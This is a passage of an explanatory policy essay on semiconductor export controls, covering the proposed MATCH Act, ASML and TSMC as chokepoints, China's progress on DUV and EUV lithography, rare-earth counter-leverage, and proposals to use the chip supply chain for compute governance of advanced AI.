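A bill now before Congress would end this gradual approach. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would ban exporting equipment to anywhere in China if China can't make comparable equipment in volume. The ban explicitly covers all immersion DUV machines, whatever their performance. The bill would also cut off nearly all American-linked supplies to any facility connected with Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The countrywide ban exempts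 existing foreign-owned fabs in China, and TSMC's Nanjing fab would fit that description.

The limits on servicing may hurt Chinese chipmakers more than the ban on sales, because they already own hundreds of immersion machines that need parts and adjustment. The bill would bar servicing at the listed firms' facilities, and it defines servicing to include repair, calibration, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. SMIC's multipatterning depends on very accurate alignment, so poorly maintained machines would reduce the yield of its most advanced chips first.

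American agencies would have 60 days to list the equipment and facilities, and would have to start negotiating with allies at once. If an allied supplier country had not adopted equivalent controls after 150 days, the agencies would have to impose them on that country's companies. They could delay this once, by up to 90 days, if the ally was taking verifiable steps. The law would expire after five years.

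The bill reaches ASML through an extreme version of the foreign direct product rule. This version covers foreign machines that have any controlled American content or contain chips presumably designed or made with American technology, which includes almost any modern machine. The agencies could also restrict what ASML does with essential American components, such as the lasers that its San Diego subsidiary Cymer makes for DUV machines. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a company that defied the rule could lose access to American technology, be fined or even have its assets seized.

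The harshest of these penalties, cutting ASML off from American technology, would be very awkward to use. ASML gets its EUV light sources from San Diego, so a cutoff would stop deliveries to TSMC, Intel and every maker of advanced AI chips. Threats of fines, or of a ban on particular components in machines bound for China, are more believable.

The MATCH Act's sponsors come from both parties. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) describes two gaps they want to close: Chinese firms use front companies and subsidiaries to get around restrictions on named buyers, and allies sell and service equipment that American firms may not. A countrywide ban deals with front companies because it applies to every buyer. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* adds that the equipment supports China's military modernisation. American toolmakers would also benefit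 if their foreign competitors lost the same customers.

The Dutch government has rejected the bill, telling Politico that its reach over ASML was unacceptable between partners, Stanciuc reported in November in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says the government objected on grounds of sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML. The sovereignty argument has some force, because the Netherlands already controls exports of these machines and would lose the power to decide individual cases.

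The economic risk is harder to estimate. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), citing the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, which is close to everything ASML sells in China. But China's share of ASML's sales had fallen to roughly 16% in the first half of 2026. Chipmakers elsewhere are short of equipment, so ASML could probably resell some of the machines to them, but it couldn't replace the service income from machines already in China.

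The MATCH Act was not law in early December 2026. Its best chance of becoming law is the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July on a plan to put three export-control measures aimed at China into that bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three chip-export bills on 3 December. The MATCH Act is probably one of the three, but its final wording may be milder than the April text. *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* (Tom's Hardware) reports that an amendment already removed a blanket ban on one type of etching machine.

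### How far have the controls held China back?

SMIC has made more progress without EUV than many people expected, but it remains well behind TSMC. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at roughly half of TSMC's density through 2030.

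The gap in total output is far wider. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, and Nvidia's would have that of 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power. Huawei has also put off selling its AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeds supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

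*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted the site's cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing power. Horinger is still one of China's largest data centres, and they found only two others there likely to match or slightly exceed it.

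Cottier and Bye plausibly attribute Huawei's lag to American export controls, but the Horinger site is poor evidence about lithography. Most of its chips are Ascend 910Cs, many of which reportedly contain dies from TSMC, so the site partly reflects how many chips Huawei obtained before TSMC cut off supply through Sophgo. Epoch AI also finds that Huawei's tightest limit in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor. It expects the weakness of Huawei's processors, which the lack of EUV makes worse, to become the main limit only around 2028. Denying EUV may therefore matter more in a few years than it does now.

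The United States could also undo much of the effect by selling China finished chips. It still allows exports of Nvidia's H200 case by case. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as an H100, so three million would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output.

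### China's own lithography machines

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret project in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. Former ASML engineers had reverse-engineered the company's designs, and the team had used parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor. It generated EUV light but had not made a working chip, largely because the team struggled to obtain optics as good as Zeiss's. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

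In October 2026 there were two more developments, but no report of a working chip. Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed an EUV light source with a claimed 90% of its components made in China. It produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production (Li, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, 2026). ASML's current sources produce roughly 500 watts. With only 15 watts, an ASML machine that handles 220 wafers an hour would manage perhaps seven or eight.

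Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a commercially viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suspects that China's announcements of progress are partly meant to persuade Washington that the restrictions are pointless. These South Korean experts may be judging from public prototypes, while the Shenzhen project is secret. Even so, a machine that prints its first chips in 2030 would be years from volume production, which ASML reached 13 years after shipping its first prototypes.

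China is closer with immersion DUV. Potkin reports in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, has begun mass production. It plans about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML sells well over a hundred immersion machines a year. Potkin's source says the Chinese machine needs more testing and is far from matching ASML's. It may also contain foreign parts. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relays a *Financial Times* report that China's leading DUV machine, from a firm whose team Aishengna has absorbed, uses Zeiss lenses. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

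Critics argue that export controls speed up this kind of substitution, and the history of Chinese DUV partly supports them. China was funding lithography long before 2018, but its toolmakers got nowhere near volume production of immersion machines while chipmakers could buy from ASML. A new machine improves only when a fab runs it, reports its faults and puts up with poor yields, and SMIC had little reason to do that until the controls gave it one. The controls also gave Huawei a reason to pay suppliers and push fabs to use their machines, a role that Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, compares to project management.

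But faster progress in toolmaking has not made up for the machines that China can't buy. Reuters' sources on the EUV project, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of the restrictions, said that they had slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years and limited Huawei's output of advanced chips. Because of the controls, China will probably have its own machines sooner, but fewer advanced chips until then. The trade-off is less favourable for the MATCH Act than it was for the EUV controls, because a ban on immersion DUV would give Aishengna a large captive market just as it has machines to sell. Even so, 25 machines by the end of 2027 would not come close to replacing what ASML supplies and maintains.

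### China's counter-leverage

China refines around 90% of the world's rare earths and makes a similar share of the strongest permanent magnets. ASML's machines use these magnets in the motors that move the wafer and mask. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them.

That October China announced much broader rules that clearly resembled the foreign direct product rule. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, or if it had used Chinese rare-earth technology to make certain materials. The rules called for case-by-case review of exports used to make chips at 14 nanometres or below, which would have covered equipment for TSMC's most advanced chips.

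The threat won a concession from the United States within weeks. After Presidents Trump and Xi met on 30 October 2025, China suspended the new rules until 10 November 2026. In return, the United States suspended for a year its recent rule extending the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. That rule was aimed at the same subsidiaries that the MATCH Act's sponsors complain about. The truce did not cover the April licences, which let China slow deliveries to a single company or country without announcing anything new.

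A short interruption in the supply of magnet material from China would do TSMC little harm, because ASML needs only modest amounts and has had time to prepare. Car and weapons makers would run short sooner, and their complaints probably swayed the US government in 2025. A cut-off lasting a year or more would do more harm, because new mines and refineries outside China take years to build, and ASML's many small suppliers may hold much less stock than ASML does.

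## Could this supply chain be used to govern AI computing power?

Governments use export controls to limit which countries get advanced chips. Some researchers would also use the same chokepoints to find out who is building the most powerful AI systems, and to slow or stop that work if it became too dangerous. They call this compute governance. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for it, and many later proposals build on that argument.

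AI systems need data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy once they leak, but chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make them easier to govern. Large clusters are detectable because they use so much power. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Chips are excludable, because whoever holds them can keep others from using them. They are quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and measure their speed. Very few companies can make them, which strengthens the other three properties. A developer who wanted untracked "ghost chips" would need a private fab, and building one anywhere near the state of the art would be extremely difficult.

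Governments could use these properties for visibility (knowing who is developing advanced AI), allocation (influencing who gets computing power) and enforcement (acting against those who break the rules). Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which specific policies would be desirable.

### What ASML, TSMC and Nvidia could each do

ASML installs and services its EUV machines, so it knows where they are and roughly how many wafers they can expose. That capacity limits the world's output of leading-edge chips. ASML could also decide which fab gets the next machine, or refuse to supply machines, parts and upgrades to a fab that broke the rules. But it can't single out an AI developer, because the same machine prints phone processors and AI processors.

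TSMC can count the wafers it makes for each design. It decides which customers get scarce capacity and can refuse a customer altogether, as it did with Huawei in 2020.

A chip designer such as Nvidia knows what its chips can do and who first buys them. It could also build controls into the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the feasibility of 20 hardware mechanisms, from registries to off-switches. A chip registry needs engineering work but no new science, while off-switches built into the chip still need research. Software that checks a chip's location is also fairly close to being ready. Servers at known places send the chip a coded challenge and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge being sent must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away.

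Controls closer to the user can be more selective, but they have to cover more companies and places. ASML is one firm that sells EUV machines to a few customers, while Nvidia's chips end up in data centres around the world.

### Tracking chips from the fab to the data centre

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk. The paper calls the concentrated chip supply chain a "governance asset". New chips come from a few fabs, so tracking them is much easier than finding chips already sold, some of which smugglers have moved without leaving records.

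Barnett therefore advises governments to let chipmaking equipment spread only to places likely to comply with a future verification system. Today's export controls are instead based mostly on whether the buyer is a rival. Barnett's test could exclude a friendly country that would never admit inspectors and allow a rival that would.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the system Barnett has in mind. Barnett is a co-author, so the two papers aren't independent support for each other. The agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, slightly below the scale of leading models in mid-2025. It would also move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared, monitored sites.

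Inspectors would monitor new chips from the fabs that make the processors and high-bandwidth memory, through testing, packaging and assembly, until the chips were installed at a declared site. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors weigh, and sometimes x-ray, large vehicles leaving former missile plants. They admit that chips are harder to inspect, because a chip's function isn't visible from the outside. But unusually large memories and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices distinguish today's AI chips from phone chips.

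The draft is stricter about equipment than about chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but each transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the consensus of an executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Taken literally, this would let China veto ASML's deliveries to TSMC. The draft also restricts research on better ways to make AI chips, which accounts for much of TSMC's and ASML's research spending. Agreeing on who should invite inspectors might be harder than designing the inspections, because inspectors would have to do much of their work in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and the United States does not formally recognise as a state.

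Scher and colleagues say the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet. They present the agreement as a goal to work towards in stages.

### How quickly would a cut-off work?

Nobody has cut TSMC off from its suppliers, so the delays in this table are rough estimates.

| What is withheld | When the effect begins | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| New EUV machines | About a year later | Every installed machine and every existing chip |
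| Parts and service | Within weeks or months | Existing chips, and the fab for a while at falling yield |
| Foundry production for one customer | About four months later | That customer's existing chips |
| Finished chips | At once | The buyer's existing chips |

A new EUV machine takes months to install and qualify, and a wafer then spends several more months in the fab. If ASML stopped all deliveries, chip production would start to fall short about a year later. The 250 to 300 machines already installed would keep running. A year without deliveries would mean 70 fewer machines, enough to make about 20 gigawatts of AI chips a year by Patel's estimate, and would leave total EUV capacity about a fifth lower than otherwise. AI companies might barely be affected, since they could outbid phone makers for the remaining capacity.

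Withholding parts and service works faster because it affects machines already in use. It would also hurt many customers besides the intended target, since TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025. A government might threaten this to stop something it considered catastrophic, but the threat would be hard to believe in a dispute over one AI developer.

Refusing to make one customer's chips is much more precise. Huawei's case suggests this would take about four months to take effect, because TSMC had that long to deliver wafers already in production. But the customer would keep the chips it already has, which last for years. Suppose the computing power sold has doubled every year and each chip runs for five years. Because most of the stock would be new, 77% of its computing power would still be running three years after all sales stopped.

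None of these measures could stop a training run already under way. A government would need control of the data centre to do that. Scher and colleagues therefore want to find existing chips as well as track new ones, and argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. Their rules are stricter for equipment because a chip works for a few years, but a fab can produce chips for many. They estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if countries dismantled the existing chips and the whole supply chain, but they prefer to monitor both so that people can keep using today's AI.

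### What a count at the foundry misses

In October 2024 TSMC told American and Taiwanese authorities that a chip it had made for a customer might have reached a restricted company. According to the *Taipei Times*, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, had found TSMC's silicon in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. The United States later blacklisted Sophgo, the TSMC customer suspected of passing on the chips. It also blacklisted PowerAir, a Singapore company that the *South China Morning Post* had reported may have played a role.

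An accurate count at TSMC would not have exposed this. TSMC knew how many dies it had made and who had ordered them, but not where they would end up. It says in its annual report that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the final products, and that foundries may be unable to independently check the performance features that export controls often depend on. TSMC has a legal interest in saying so, but the technical point is sound. Huawei's later 910C joins two dies in one package, so the finished chip performs better than either die alone.

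American rules that took effect on 19 November 2026 focus less on the chip and more on the customer. TSMC could previously make certain Chinese designs after checking that their computing power fell below the limits, but it must now presume that affected customers' advanced chips are controlled. Morales (2026) notes in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that fabs can no longer rely on the customer's own specifications.

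The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC has halted affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets an American licence. Chinese designers can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometre chips if they use no high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC must also check customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes more closely. The checks extend to overseas subsidiaries, which American senators had asked the government in June to deal with, according to TechNews' *美跨黨派議員促川普政府，阻中國海外子公司向台積電下單 AI 晶片* (2026). One source said that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the new rules began, two years after the diversion came to light.

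The stricter approach probably catches more front companies, but also stops some harmless chips for phones, televisions and cars. It does little to stop smugglers from later buying chips that TSMC makes for an approved designer such as Nvidia. A registry that tracked each chip to its data centre would narrow that gap. Ansari considers such a registry practical partly because fewer than two dozen plants made chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. Someone would still have to check that the chips were where the registry listed them.

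### Faster algorithms and rival suppliers

Better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability. Barnett cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Sixteen H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites, need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. At a factor of 3 a year, the requirement would fall 27-fold in three years, and the same chips could then train an equally capable model in about 27 days. At a factor of 60 a year, the same reduction would take only ten months.

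Scher and colleagues would respond by restricting research into better algorithms, which they think is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. But governments would find ideas much harder to inspect than fabs, and Barnett concedes that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research. A more modest reply is that developers with the most chips use the better algorithms too, so the most capable systems should still appear first in the largest clusters. Controls on those clusters could give governments some time before everyone else caught up, but they would be a poor basis for a permanent ban.

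Developers can also spread training across many small sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Mueller, a critic whom Ansari discusses, argues that governing AI computing would require total control of distributed computing, which is unrealistic. Spreading out training would make it harder to detect from satellite images or power bills. It would be less effective against counting chips as they leave the fab, because a distributed run needs at least as much computing power as a concentrated one.

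Ball (2025), an American policy researcher, accepts in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that chips are physical and easier for policymakers to track than software, and that American export controls had worked reasonably well. Ball argues that the controls also made China redouble its efforts to build its own chip industry. Ball calls China's success inevitable and predicts that compute governance will then no longer work as a tool of foreign policy.

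This argument lacks a date, which weakens it. China is probably many years from producing EUV machines in volume, so the controls could matter for most of the period Barnett is worried about. Scher and colleagues propose to reduce the incentive to build a separate industry by giving members access to chips under inspection. But China would have to trust that the supply would continue, and its experience since 2019 gives it good reason not to.

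### Who would hold the controls?

Compute governance would give a few governments power over a technology that everyone else also wants. Sastry and colleagues warn that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse a chip registry, and that controls could expose private data and commercial secrets. They recommend exempting small-scale and non-AI computing and applying legal safeguards to the rest. Remote off-switches would raise the sharpest objections, since any country that imported the chips would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the switches. The Dutch reaction to the MATCH Act shows that even a close ally can resent much milder measures.

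Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. That reply is strong for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but others will see a large and certain transfer of power to Washington and Beijing to prevent something that may never happen.

Ball adds that controls tend to grow. American officials began in 2022 with what they called a "small yard" of restricted products, and within about two years they wrote rules for large data centres and advanced AI models worldwide. The Trump administration withdrew those rules in May 2025, so controls can also shrink. But the November 2026 rules support Ball's point, because they cover ordinary 16-nanometre chips on the grounds that AI chips might be hidden among them.

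Ball's other main objection is that monitoring inside the chip would be at least a security hole required by law and at worst a way for governments to watch all AI computing. Ball cites the Chinese hackers who got into American telephone networks partly through systems built for police wiretaps. This objection applies much less to tracking at the fab, because a government can't learn what a chip computes from a serial number and a record of owners. But it also can't use them to tell a dangerous training run from a harmless one, so a government that wanted to control how people use chips would need inspectors or the kind of monitoring that Ball opposes.

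### A narrow chain or a resilient one?

Advanced chip production is easier to inspect when it is concentrated in a few fabs, but spreading it out reduces the risk from an earthquake, blockade or war in Taiwan. TSMC has begun to spread out. Its first Arizona fab started volume production of 4-nanometre chips in late 2024. TSMC plans to make 3-nanometre chips at a second Arizona fab from the second half of 2027 and at its second fab in Kumamoto, Japan. It is preparing its 2-nanometre fabs in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, so the newest production remains in Taiwan for now.

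These plants make monitoring only slightly harder. They add sites to inspect, but TSMC still runs them, ASML still supplies the EUV machines, and the United States and Japan already control exports of chipmaking equipment. The plants could even help, because a control system based almost entirely on fabs in Taiwan would fail if those fabs stopped producing. China's own fabs, which no outsider monitors, would then make a larger share of the advanced chips still being produced.

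The conflict is more serious higher up the chain. A second maker of EUV machines would protect TSMC against a fire at Zeiss or a Dutch export ban, but it would also give excluded buyers another possible supplier. That risk would depend largely on where the firm was based, since a Japanese one would probably follow American controls and a Chinese one would not.

Spare capacity is the hardest point on which to reconcile secure chip supply with limits on AI computing power. To replace lost Taiwanese production quickly, other countries would need fabs that stood partly idle in normal times. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would let its executive council cap annual production of AI chips to prevent excess capacity from building up, because a country that left the agreement could use that capacity to race towards superintelligence.
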